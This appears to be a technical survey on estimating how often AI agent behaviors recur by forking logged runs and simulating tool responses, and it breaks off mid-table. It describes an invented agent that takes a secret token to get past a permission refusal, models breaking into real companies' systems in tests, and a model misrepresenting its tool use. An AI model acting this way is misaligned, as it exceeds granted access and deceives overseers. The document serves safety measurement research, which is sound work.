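# Simulating tool and web responses when a resampled AI agent departs from its recorded log

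## Forked agent runs and the point where recorded tool responses stop applying

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools such as a command shell, a web browser or a company's databases. The model writes a tool call, and the surrounding software executes it and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next call. Agents sometimes do notable things, like deleting records or working around a restriction. Researchers who find such an act in a log usually want to know how often the agent would do it again in the same situation, so they restart the agent many times from a saved point shortly before the act and count the repeats. The restarted agent soon makes calls that the log does not contain, so the researchers need another source of responses, and the accuracy of the count depends on the quality of those responses.

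### What a log holds and what it leaves out

The ordered record of one agent run is a trajectory. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes it as a starting context followed by pairs of action and tool response, with a score at the end:

$$\tau = (s_0;\ a_1, o_1;\ \dots;\ a_n, o_n;\ y).$$

The context $s$ is the model's full input before it acts: its instructions, the tool descriptions and all the messages so far. The model samples each action $a_k$ from its probability distribution over possible actions, given the context at that step. The tool response is $o_k$, and the score for the outcome is $y$.

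The formula omits the state of the outside world, $w$, which includes the files on a disk, the rows of a database, the clock and the current version of a web page. A tool response depends on both the call and this state, $o_k = T(a_k, w_k)$, and the call may change the state. The log holds only what the tools returned about $w$, which can be very little. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, rebuilt one finished run in two ways inside AppWorld, a test environment of simulated phone, mail and music apps. The database rows of the two copies matched. When Liu and Lu sent both copies the same request for a password-reset code, the copies returned the same response but wrote different rows, because they were at different positions in their sequence of random numbers, which the checks had not covered.

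Some logs don't even include the tool responses. Khatchadourian (2026) reports in *Replayable Financial Agents* that his logging software left the lists of tool outputs empty when it rewrote certain records. Such a log still shows which tools the agent used, but nobody can use it to restart the agent partway through the run.

### Why one sighting says little

Since the model draws its actions at random, a trajectory is one of many possible ones. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories by running coding agents ten times on each of 500 software-repair tasks, under twelve configurations. One of the agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so on more than a third of the tasks a single run could have either succeeded or failed. Runs typically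 diverged within the first few percent of their text, even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most probable next word.

If a behavior appears in the only run examined, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. But researchers usually choose the run because it contains the behavior, and a search through enough logs will turn up acts that almost never happen. The true rate could therefore be well below 2.5%.

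Anthropic encountered the problem of recorded tool responses no longer applying in its September 2026 assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. One model had shown apparent good judgment by stopping its attack when it recognized that the target was a real company. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the new runs.

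### Forking a run, step by step

In an invented case, a company asks an agent to find out why some customers receive the same notification twice. For twenty steps the agent reads code and server logs. At step 21 it asks the notification service's administration interface for a list of active senders, and the interface returns a refusal because the agent's account lacks permission. At step 22 the agent lists the files in a deployment folder. At step 23 it opens one and finds the service's secret token, a kind of password used between programs. At step 24, without anyone's authorization, it repeats the refused request with the token attached and gets the list.

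To learn how often the agent would do it, researchers first choose a fork point, the step of the logged trajectory from which they restart the agent. Step 22 is a natural choice because the agent has just read the refusal and has not yet looked for a way around it. The cut must not separate a request from its result. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026) examined all 317,296 possible cut points in 5,540 public agent logs. At 36,251 of these points, the cut separated a model request from its result, and a run cannot simply continue from there.

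A late fork stays close to the behavior, but the agent tends to continue what it was already doing. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's permitted scope into the transcript of Claude Mythos 5, another model from the incidents. The model stopped in 90% of restarts when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. An early fork avoids some of this, but the run is longer and has many more tool calls to answer. Shah points out that redrawing one step also redraws every random step after it, so the result describes the whole run from the fork onward, not the single decision at the fork. A recurrence rate, the probability that a new run from a fork point shows the behavior, is therefore specific to its fork point.

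Next the researchers restore the context by loading the logged messages through step 21 word for word. They also have to restore the outside world. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) did this for software-repair tasks by starting a fresh container (an isolated, disposable computing environment) and rerunning the logged commands up to the fork. Over 11,702 commands, 99.99% of the return codes matched the log. This is a coarse check, since a return code mainly shows whether a command succeeded, but these tasks take place almost entirely inside the container. Much of an agent's other work has effects outside it. If the agent sent an email, cutting the log before that step removes the email from the record but not from the recipient's inbox. Nakajima warns that the fork then starts in a world where the "undone" action has already happened.

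Researchers run the model from the restored point many times, for example 100, and each new run is called a continuation. They label each continuation as showing the behavior or not, using either a fixed rule or a second language model as grader. The rule needs a time limit. Anthropic's 5.5% is the share of continuations that stopped within ten actions. If each further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, about 43% would have stopped within a hundred actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and a model that has settled into continuing might never stop.

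If 30 of 100 continuations use the token, the estimated recurrence rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 40% by Wilson's formula, which Shah also uses. That interval covers only random sampling error. Wrong tool responses add a separate error, which needs its own formulas and does not shrink with more continuations.

### Two ways to leave the log

Suppose one continuation from step 22 ignores the deployment folder and searches the company's wiki for the person responsible for the interface. The log has no response to that search. This kind of divergence, an unlogged call, is easy to detect because looking up the call in the log finds no match.

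In another continuation, the agent files an access request, which the company's system would grant. The response to this request must come from outside the log, because the original agent never made one. The agent then repeats its call from step 21 exactly. The log has a matching entry for this call, a refusal, but it is now wrong because the account has permission. In the notation above, $a$ is the same and $w$ has changed. An agent that receives the old refusal may well go looking for a token. The real system would have returned the list, giving the agent no reason to look, so the stale response would cause the behavior that the researchers are trying to count.

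Divergence by changed state is harder to catch. In *TVCACHE*, Kumar, Kataria and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in which an agent prints a file, patches it and prints it again. The two print commands are identical, but the correct responses differ. A store that looks up responses by tool name and arguments, like the one in *The Log is the Agent* (2026), cannot distinguish them. TVCACHE therefore reuses a stored result only if the agent's earlier calls also match, or at least those that can change the state. A continuation can also get a wrong response without taking any new action, if it skips a change that the original agent made and then repeats one of that agent's later reads.

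### How fast the log runs out

Suppose each call matches the log with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The share of continuations that still match the log after $n$ calls is then $0.8^n$, which is 51% after three calls and 11% after ten. The average continuation makes four matching calls before its first miss. Even with a probability of 0.99 per call, 90% of continuations still match after ten calls but only 13% after 200, and agent runs with hundreds of calls are common.

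Gonuguntla ran two small open models at temperature 0 and forked their runs at 30% and at 70% of their length. She continued each fork with the same model and compared the new commands with the original ones.

| Model | Fork position | Continuations that left the log | Share of later logged actions reached before leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 95.5% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 90.1% | 62.7% |
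| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 53.3% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70% | 50.0% | 85.8% |

At the early fork, the smaller model departed from the log at its very first action in 35% of cases, and the larger in 6%. Gonuguntla attributes much of this gap to the compressed number formats in which the two models ran, rather than to their size. The simple formula fails here because no single matching probability would produce these results. About half of the larger model's continuations copied the log to the end, while the early forks that did leave it first matched it for 17 actions on average. Temperature 0 keeps runs together longer than ordinary sampling would, but comparing exact command strings counts harmless rewording as departure. When a different model took over at the fork, only 3% to 39% of the later actions came before the first departure, which matters to anyone who tests a new model on an old model's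 logs.

Recorded responses seem to apply no more often in other settings. Kumar and colleagues found that between 14% and 25% of calls in terminal tasks could reuse a stored result, compared with 33% for database queries and 64% for questions about videos. Their store pooled many runs of the same task, so a single log would have matched less often. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports a web-browsing experiment in which researchers removed the agent's first choice of page element and let it continue. Its later choices matched the original run only about a quarter of the time. The experiment forced the agent to depart from that run, whereas an agent free to choose would often have made the same first choice.

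Continuations that leave the log have to stay in the count, so they need tool responses. In the notification case, a continuation that follows the log to step 24 uses the token by definition, so keeping only the continuations that never leave the log would give an estimate of 100%. Runs can also reach the same outcome through different tool calls. On 50 invented data-repair cases, one of Khatchadourian's agents gave the same recorded decision in all three trials 84% of the time, but called the same tools in the same order only 26% of the time. The 84% figure may overstate the agent's consistency, since his software filled in a default decision whenever it could not read one.

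### What can answer the calls

A tool response can come from four sources. A recording returns the logged response whenever a call matches an entry. A restored machine executes the call in a saved copy of the original files and programs. A live service, as it exists today, receives the call. A language model can write the response that the tool would plausibly have given.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used all four at once to replay coding work by OpenAI staff. A language model wrote the tool responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and read-only access to network services. They describe two problems that lead to such mixtures: rebuilding the whole outside state is often infeasible, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that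 the test is meant to predict. They note that the original conversation helps less once the new run takes a substantially different path.

The source of the tool responses determines what the count measures. Khatchadourian's framework for repeating agent runs, the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH), distinguishes live reruns from controlled replays. In a live rerun, the agent calls the real tools again, so a difference between runs can come from the agent or from changed responses. In a controlled replay, the experimenter supplies a frozen environment or a fixed policy for answering calls. A month after the notification incident, the interface may grant the agent access, or someone may have replaced the token. A live rerun would then estimate how often the agent takes a token in the company as it is now. That estimate can be useful, but the recurrence rate concerns the situation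 in the log, so the researchers need a controlled replay to measure it.

A list of canned responses is not enough to simulate a tool. Khatchadourian also asks for an explicit rule for calls that match nothing and a reset of any simulated state between attempts. Without the reset, permission granted in the first continuation would still be in force in the second, so an agent that repeated the refused call there would succeed instead of being refused again. In a system that mixes simulated and live responses, a single read from a live service brings current data into a run whose other data dates from the day of the log.

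## How a wrong tool response changes an estimated recurrence rate

One wrong tool response can redirect the rest of a continuation and change its outcome. Over many continuations, such changes raise or lower the estimated recurrence rate. To work out by how much, researchers must first decide which true rate to compare the estimate with.

### The rate and the environment it belongs to

Let $s_f$ be the agent's context at the fork point and $\pi$ the agent, meaning the model with its sampling settings and surrounding software. The environment is a set of probabilities $P(o \mid s, a)$: the chance that the tools return response $o$ when the agent makes call $a$ in context $s$. The variable $B$ is 1 if the continuation shows the behavior within the time limit, and 0 if it doesn't. The recurrence rate is then

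$$\theta_P = \Pr(B = 1 \mid s_f, \pi, P).$$

The definition of the recurrence rate has to include the environment, because the true rate can differ between the company as logged and the company today. Suppose that in the notification case the agent takes the token in 30% of continuations under the original conditions, and that in half of these it first repeats the refused call. If its account has since received permission, the repeated call succeeds and the agent doesn't take the token in those continuations. An experiment run under today's conditions would then correctly measure today's rate as 15%, which is 15 points below the rate under the logged conditions.

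*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) addresses the same problem in the Bing search engine's advertising system. It follows the philosopher David Lewis in treating a statement about what would have happened as a description of an alternate world that resembles ours except for specified differences. One of its questions is how Bing would have performed with a different scoring model if neither users nor advertisers had reacted to the change. Nobody could run that experiment, but the question has a definite answer because it specifies how the alternate world differs from ours. Researchers who fork an agent run can likewise specify that the company's systems are as they stood that day and that no human answers a message during the run.

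The log rarely settles every fact about that day. For example, it may not show whether the company would have granted an access request. Ahmed and Khalil (2026) filled many such gaps in *Memphis*. They had a language model direct two workers in Cairo over chat to build desk lamps, then turned the transcripts into a simulated city. Ahmed and Khalil kept the facts the workers had observed and, for each version of the city, drew new plausible values for the rest, such as the stock of shops nobody had visited. The simulated environment is then an average over the worlds that fit the record, which is often the best available definition of "the world as it was".

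### Sampling error and bias

Let $\hat P$ be the environment that the response source actually provides, and suppose $k$ of $n$ continuations show the behavior. The error of the estimate has two parts:

$$\frac{k}{n} - \theta_P = \left(\frac{k}{n} - \theta_{\hat P}\right) + \left(\theta_{\hat P} - \theta_P\right).$$

The first part is sampling error. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives a short proof that this error averages to zero if the experimenter restores the fork state, draws fresh continuations from the same model, and decides what to measure before drawing them. The choice of fork may depend on the original run but not on the new continuations. Researchers may therefore fork a run because it contains something alarming, as long as they leave that run out of the count and don't redefine the behavior after reading the continuations.

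For 6 sightings in 100 continuations, Wilson's formula gives the interval

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $\hat p = 0.06$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, which comes to 2.8% to 12.5%. The simpler normal approximation would collapse to zero width if the behavior never appeared. Wilson's interval for 0 sightings in 100 runs up to 3.7%. OpenAI, in a post on its alignment blog, notes that a behavior with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of turning up at least once in 100,000 samples. With 100 continuations, the rate has to be about 3% for the same chance.

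The second part, $\theta_{\hat P} - \theta_P$, is the bias from wrong tool responses, and it does not depend on $n$. Suppose the simulated rate is 6% and the real rate is 12%. The interval from 100 continuations barely contains the real rate. If the behavior recurs in 600 of 10,000 continuations, the interval shrinks to between 5.6% and 6.5% and excludes the real rate. The typical total error (the square root of the mean squared error) falls only from about 6.5 percentage points to 6.0 with a hundred times as many continuations. Discarding continuations that the response source cannot handle adds another bias that more runs don't remove.

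Williams and colleagues use the term "environment fidelity error" for the part of an estimate's error that comes from differences between the simulated and the real environment. Before looking at production data for GPT-5.4, they predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses the model would use its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The rate in production was 35.2 per 100,000. The study used 1.3 million conversations, so a shortage of data does not explain this 21-fold error. They suspect that their sampling software differed from the production software, and have since corrected it. They calculate that with a perfectly simulated environment, their largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They also found that errors from the environment and errors from outdated conversations can partly cancel, so an estimate can be accurate overall even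 when both errors are substantial.

### How far small errors can move the rate

A given amount of error in the tool responses can cause only a limited amount of bias. Total variation distance measures that error. For a call $a$ in context $s$, this distance, $\varepsilon(s, a)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and simulated environments assign to the same set of responses. If the real interface refuses a request 90% of the time and times out otherwise, while the simulated one always refuses, the distance is 0.1.

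Ahmed and Khalil prove the limit by imagining two copies of a continuation, one in each environment:

1. Both copies start at the fork point. As long as their contexts agree, the agent has the same probabilities in both, so a single random draw can supply the next action for both.
2. The two responses come from a joint draw that makes them coincide as often as the two distributions allow. They then differ with probability exactly $\varepsilon(s, a)$.
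3. If the responses never differ, the two continuations are identical and $B$ has the same value in both. The two rates can therefore differ by no more than the probability that the copies separate at some point.
4. The copies can separate for the first time at only one step. Adding up the chances for each step gives

$$\left|\theta_P - \theta_{\hat P}\right| \le \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}\left[\varepsilon(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

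where $H$ is the number of steps after the fork and the expectation runs over what the agent does in the real environment. The result is a version of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced into reinforcement learning in 2002. It weights each error by how often this agent gets into the situation where the error occurs, so a simulator can be hopeless at tools the agent never uses. The argument works equally well with the two environments exchanged. That is convenient, because researchers can average over simulated continuations, which they have, instead of real ones, which they don't. They would still need $\varepsilon$ itself. Ahmed and Khalil did not estimate it, and they note that the bound therefore gives no numerical guarantee for their own simulation.

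If every step is off by at most 1%, the sum over fifty steps is 0.5. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that simple addition overstates the damage, because it keeps charging for copies that have already separated. At each step at least 99% of the remaining overlap survives, so after fifty steps the two environments still share at least $0.99^{50}$ of their probability, and the gap is at most $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 0.39. The same calculation for other cases gives:

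| Largest error per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | nearly 100% |

No better general bound exists for these inputs. Suppose a service never refuses a request, but its simulated version refuses 1% of requests at random. An agent that looks for a workaround after every refusal, and at no other time, has a real rate of zero and a simulated rate of 39.5% over fifty calls. Lobel and Parr prove tightness with a similar construction, in which the wrong model adds a small probability at each step of entering a state that can't be left.

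For a behavior with a true rate of 0.1%, a possible gap of 39 points means the simulated rate could be anywhere from zero to about 40%, which is too wide a range to be useful. To keep the gap no larger than the rate itself, the error per step would have to stay below about 0.002%. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 consecutive correct responses, even with a checker that recognized every wrong one. A language model that writes a server log with invented timestamps will almost never reproduce the real log word for word, so the total variation distance is close to 1 at the first such call. The bound then allows any bias, although the timestamps may not affect what the agent does.

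### Responses that trigger or block the behavior

A more informative formula keeps track of what each response leads to. Let $\hat V(s, a, o)$ be the probability that the agent goes on to show the behavior in the simulated environment after it receives response $o$. Then

$$\theta_P - \theta_{\hat P} = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}\left[\sum_{o}\left(P(o \mid s_t, a_t) - \hat P(o \mid s_t, a_t)\right)\hat V(s_t, a_t, o)\right].$$

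This is an equality. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the same decomposition, for general rewards, as a step toward the total-variation bound. The bound replaces $\hat V$ with its worst case. The equality keeps $\hat V$, so wrongly substituting one response for another contributes nothing if both leave the agent equally likely to misbehave. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) relies on a similar fact to train agents on learned models of their environments, which can leave out aspects of the world that are irrelevant to the task.

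Suppose a real service refuses one particular request in 0.2% of continuations and the agent works around half of these refusals, so the workaround occurs in 0.1% of continuations. A simulator that refuses the request in 1% of continuations raises the estimated rate to 0.5%, five times the true rate. A simulator that never refuses gets only 0.2% of the responses to this request wrong, but it lowers the estimate to zero. Formatting errors in all the other responses might not change the estimate. An overall accuracy score for simulated responses would therefore be barely affected by the errors that change the estimated rate.

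*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), which measures whether agents stray beyond the scope of their instructions, describes a test environment that had this fault. Its database returned records in the order the software had generated them, so an agent that widened its search received the fifty most compliant records. The agent could not reach the records it was not supposed to touch, whatever it intended, so the experiment could not detect that form of drift. The database also returned an empty result for query syntax it did not recognize, where a real system would have reported an error. The experimenters found the first fault by auditing their setup for ways it might be protecting the agent, not through a failing test. They lost 51 runs to the faults. They also made mistakes in the analysis, which bias a rate just as wrong responses do. A summary table omitted one of the scored rules and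 showed zeros for a violation that had occurred in 17 of 20 runs.

Large errors can also be nearly harmless, because the effect of a wrong response depends on how much slack the agent's plan has. In the Cairo transcripts, technicians missed a promised time in 3 of 5 cases. The simulated technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of their promises, so their rate of missed promises was about 0.6 too low. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that realistic delays of 30 to 60 minutes would have reduced the total for an agent with a hint sheet by only about 0.04 of its 9.2 lamps per trial, because it had usually ordered the wiring days before it needed it. Delays of two hours on the day of collection would have reduced the total by 1.2 to 2.3 lamps. Both estimates ignore lamps beyond the ninth.

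They divide the errors in a simulator's responses into three kinds, according to what would reduce them. More simulated runs would not reduce any of them. First, a language model may depart from the facts it was given, which audits can catch. Second, facts based on a handful of observations may be inaccurate, and more observations improve them only slowly. Estimating the technicians' lateness to within ten percentage points would take about 65 cases, or thirteen experiments like theirs. Third, the simulator may face situations that nobody observed, and the only remedy is to observe them.

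### Calls without a trustworthy response

Bottou and colleagues state that an analyst can replay old data through a changed system only if they know every causal dependency between the change and the measurement. This is possible for an image classifier, because a new classifier can process the old images and the formula for its score is known, but it was not possible for Bing's advertising, because nobody knew how users would have clicked on a page they never saw. In a forked agent run, each tool response between the fork and the behavior is one of these dependencies.

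For their own problem, they gave more weight to logged cases that the changed system would have produced more often. They had deliberately randomized the system and had 22 million result pages. Gonuguntla explains why this method is hard to apply to agents. A run's weight is the product of one probability ratio per step, and after fifty steps almost no logged run has meaningful weight. An agent's actions are also free text, so most of the actions a new model might take never appear in the logs.

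They also report two intervals, one for the limits of the sample and another for conditions that the data barely cover. If the first is wide, they need more data, and if the second is wide, they need a different experiment. Researchers who fork an agent can do something similar by marking every response they do not trust. Suppose that, of 100 continuations, 6 show the behavior and 80 run to the end without it, all on trusted responses, while the other 14 receive an untrusted response before the outcome is settled. In the real environment, all of those 14 might have shown the behavior, or none, so the rate lies between 6% and 20%, sampling error aside. Running ten thousand continuations would locate the two ends of that range more precisely but would not narrow it. To narrow it, researchers could run some of the doubtful continuations against the real environment.

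This range is often much more informative than the total-variation bound because errors that occur after the outcome is settled don't affect it. However, it depends on correctly identifying which responses can be trusted, and a stale refusal looks trustworthy when it matches a recorded call.

### Causal Agent Replay

Researchers can test whether a particular response matters by changing it and running the agent again. Shah's Causal Agent Replay provides a vocabulary and software for such experiments. It was originally designed to find the step that caused a failure. Shah reports that language models that read a transcript and name the responsible step are right only about 14% of the time on one benchmark, and that the step that carries out a harmful act is usually not the one at which the agent decided on it.

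Shah treats a run as a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its direct causes and on independent random noise. Here the variables are the run's contexts, actions and tool responses. An intervention replaces one of these equations and leaves the others in force. Shah defines five interventions, here with invented examples from the notification case:

| Intervention | What changes at the chosen step | Example |
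|---|---|---|
| `do_resample` | The same model draws its action again | Restart the agent at step 22 |
| `do_action` | The experimenter sets the action | Make the agent ask the interface's owner for access |
| `do_observation` | The experimenter replaces the tool response | Turn the refusal at step 21 into a timeout |
| `do_context` | The experimenter edits the earlier messages | Add a rule against using other programs' tokens |
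| `do_policy` | Another model takes over | Let a newer model continue from step 22 |

The first is an ordinary fork, repeated many times to estimate a recurrence rate. The third measures the differences in $\hat V$ that the bias depends on. Suppose the agent takes the token in 30% of continuations after a refusal and in 4% after a timeout. A response source that returns a timeout in 10% of the cases where the real interface would refuse lowers the estimated rate by 2.6 percentage points.

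To find the responsible step, Shah's software resamples each step in turn, keeps everything before it as logged, and compares the outcomes with that of the original run. Resampling a step also redraws every later step, so an irrelevant early step appears to have an effect because the agent makes the real decision again and sometimes chooses differently. His point-of-commitment rule therefore selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. If the agent takes the token in 30% of continuations from step 22, 45% from step 23 and 100% from step 24, the rule selects step 23, where the agent opens the file that contains the token.

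The estimated point of commitment depends on the number of continuations. If one continuation in 500 backs out at step 24, a sample of a hundred will probably include none that do, while tens of thousands would give an interval for the back-out rate that excludes zero and move the estimate to step 24. Wrong tool responses can also move the estimate. If the simulated company never grants access requests, asking for access no longer prevents the outcome, and the agent appears to commit earlier than it would have in reality.

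When two steps cause a failure only in combination, resampling them one at a time can count the same responsibility twice. Shah therefore estimates Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over many combinations of logged and redrawn versions of the other steps. In a synthetic model where the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, the method assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and a third, irrelevant step almost nothing. The three values summed to 0.909, close to the theoretical 0.91. In a second synthetic model, where one of three steps was decisive, resampling one step at a time identified that step.

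Shah validates the estimators only on these synthetic models, where they recover the answer he built in. His demonstrations use mocked, reproducible tools, and he leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. The validation does not test what happens when tool responses are wrong.

### Many continuations of one situation

Wilson's interval assumes independent trials. Continuations from one fork point are independent given that fork if the model samples each one separately and the environment resets in between. But they share the same company, the same refusal and the same twenty-one steps of earlier work, so a thousand of them can establish precisely how often the agent takes the token in this situation while providing almost no information about how often it takes tokens in general.

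Suppose researchers fork twenty different logs and pool the results to answer that broader question. Continuations of the same log resemble one another, so the pooled count contains less information than its size suggests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the two extremes for groups of related test questions. If the scores within a group are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as one observation, and if they are uncorrelated, the usual formula holds. For cases in between, *GYROval* (2026) uses a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. With $m$ continuations per log and a correlation of $\rho$ between continuations of the same log, the variance grows by the factor $1 + \rho(m - 1)$. For $\rho = 0.3$:

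| Design | Continuations | Variance factor | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 logs, 100 each | 2,000 | 30.7 | 65 |
| 20 logs, 1,000 each | 20,000 | 300.7 | 67 |
| 200 logs, 10 each | 2,000 | 3.7 | 541 |

Sampling ten times as many logs multiplies the information by eight, while spending the same total on more continuations of the same logs adds almost nothing. The right balance between logs and continuations depends on $\rho$, which varies a great deal. When Claude Opus 5.5 attempted the lamp task without a hint, three times in each of five versions of the simulated city, differences between attempts in the same version accounted for 88% of the variance, so repeats were well worth having.

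The analysis must also account for the grouping. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, computes intervals by redrawing whole groups at random, and Gonuguntla did the same with her software-repair tasks, keeping all forks of a task together. Neither approach makes the results reliable when a study has very few logs. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors of this kind and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against using intervals based on the normal approximation for small, grouped data sets.

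A shared environment can link continuations even when their logs have nothing in common. Bottou and colleagues' isolation assumption requires that one trial not affect another. Without it, they write, there is only "one large trial producing a single data point". A hundred continuations that write to the same live database violate this assumption. A shared guess also links continuations, but less visibly. If researchers decide once that the company would have granted an access request, every continuation inherits that decision, so agreement among the continuations is not evidence that the decision was correct. Researchers can at least see how much the rate depends on the uncertain fact by redrawing it for different groups of continuations, as Ahmed and Khalil did for each version of their city.

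## Recorded responses served from a cassette

The log already contains real tool responses, and playing them back takes fewer resources than any other way of answering a restarted agent. A cassette is a file of recorded requests and responses that software plays back in place of the real service. The name comes from VCR, a Ruby library for testing programs that use web services. The first time a test runs, VCR sends the program's requests to the real service and saves each one with its response. On later runs it returns the saved responses to the same requests, so the test is fast, gives the same result every time and works even when the service is down. Programmers have built versions of VCR for more than a dozen other languages.

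VCR can also re-record its cassettes at regular intervals, because an outdated response makes a poor test of a program that has to work today. For measuring a recurrence rate, however, the old response is the right one, because the rate concerns the situation in the log.

### From debuggers to forked agents

Debuggers apply the same idea at a lower level. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugger for large programs such as the Firefox browser. It records everything the operating system passes to a program and later reruns the program on those inputs. During replay, it performs no file operations and instead copies their recorded results into the program's memory. A processor given the same inputs behaves the same way, so if the recording is complete, the program never requests anything that wasn't recorded.

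A forked agent breaks this arrangement on purpose, because researchers draw the model's actions anew to see what else the model might do. Most replay software for agents has a different aim. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, tested a recorder for agent runs whose "mocked" replay ran the agent's code again with the recorded model responses. The replay did not substitute recorded responses for the tool calls, so these went to the live environment, and only 2 of 10 test workloads finished. In a technical report that is also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes a later release, which plays back many tool responses as well. It has five modes:

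| Mode | What it does |
|---|---|
| Forensic | Displays the record and runs nothing |
| Semantic | Scores the recorded responses by how similar their text is |
| Exact | Reports whether the record contains what an exact rerun would need |
| Mocked | Runs the agent's code again on recorded model and tool responses |
| Intervention | Substitutes chosen responses; altered model responses reach the rerun, but altered tool responses change only the output record |

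None of these draws new actions from the model while the tools stay recorded, which is the combination that a recurrence rate needs.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) gives the user more freedom. The software marks every point where an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses a route, and the user can run any subset of these points live while the recording covers the rest. Chawla and Koul built it to test repairs, so they usually keep the model's first response fixed and run a changed tool. In one of their six incidents, an agent was asked to sell about $1,000 of stock but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Replaying the recorded order through the changed tool shows whether an added limit blocks the sale. To estimate how often an error recurs, researchers would instead run the model live with recorded tool responses. All six incidents use simulated models, so they provide no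 evidence about what happens when a real model departs from the recording.

### When a replay is exact

Chawla and Koul state that a recorded response is faithful as long as it depends only on the recorded input, and they name clocks and databases as exceptions. For an agent's tools, these exceptions are nearly the norm, since many tools exist to read databases or changing files.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, spell out the requirements for SymTrace, their software for replaying teams of agents up to a chosen step:

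1. The task, the starting state, the program code and the settings stay the same.
2. Given the same state, input and response, the agents' software does the same thing.
3. The recording includes every model response, tool response, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state.
4. The software returns a recorded response only after checking that the call has the same position and content as in the log, and it compares each rebuilt step with the original.

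These conditions guarantee the replay only up to the fork. After the fork, the model takes new actions, and eventually a call fails the content check. SymTrace therefore stops using the recording at the fork and runs both the model and the tools live.

On 536 failed runs, Luan and colleagues' software rebuilt every replayed step exactly. The same failure recurred in 80.8% of restarts after replay, compared with 68.0% when the whole task started over. The gap was about 10 percentage points where the software had replayed two or three steps and about 26 where it had replayed nine or more. The 80.8% is close to a recurrence rate averaged over many forks, but it also reflects changes in live services. For example, in one restart Wikipedia returned a rate-limit error where the log had a normal page.

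### Looking up a call

Suppose the agent in the notification case asks for the list of active senders with `GET /admin/senders?state=active&request_id=8f3a`. A typical cassette handles the request as follows:

1. The software normalizes the call. It removes details that change on every run, here the request number, and puts the rest into a standard form, for example with the arguments in alphabetical order.
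2. It computes a key, usually a hash (a short fingerprint) of the tool's name and the normalized arguments.
3. It searches the cassette for an entry with that key.
4. If it finds one, the call is a hit and the agent receives the recorded response unchanged. Otherwise the call is a miss, and a separate rule determines what the agent receives.

ActiveGraph, the agent runtime in *The Log is the Agent*, computes the key for a tool call from the tool's name and arguments. Its key for a model call covers the entire request, including all the messages so far. Any change in the agent's history therefore changes the key of the next model call, but a tool call with the same name and arguments keeps the same key whatever the agent did before.

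Normalizing too little causes needless misses. *Weblica* (2026), which presents a collection of recorded websites for training browsing agents, reports that timestamps and session tokens kept requests from matching. Each site needs its own rules about what to ignore, so *Weblica* automates writing them. An agent browses the site while software records every parameter, and the software then generates the rules and tests them with the network cut off.

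Normalizing too much makes different calls look the same. By default, both the Ruby library VCR and its R version, vcr, compare only the HTTP method and URL. In the notification case, the secret token is in a header, which this default ignores, so the refused request at step 21 and the successful one at step 24 have the same key. If the cassette always returns the earliest matching entry, an agent that uses the token is refused. If it returns each matching entry once, in order, an agent that repeats the request without the token gets the list and has no further reason to look for a token. Adding headers to the key helps only if the recording still contains them, and many recorders remove secrets before saving.

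Keys can also depend on the order of calls. Chawla and Koul number the calls to each tool, so the third call to a tool receives that tool's third recorded response. This works well when an agent prints a file, patches it and prints it again, because each print gets its own version. But the lookup ignores the arguments. If the logged agent's first wiki search was about duplicate notifications and a continuation first searches for the interface's owner, the continuation receives the results about duplicate notifications. The software raises an error when a continuation calls a tool more or fewer times than the logged agent did, but not when it makes the same number of calls to each tool in a different order.

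| What the key contains | Used by | The same file printed before and after a patch | Logged calls made in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name and arguments | *The Log is the Agent* | Both calls have the same key | Hits, even if the order affects the response |
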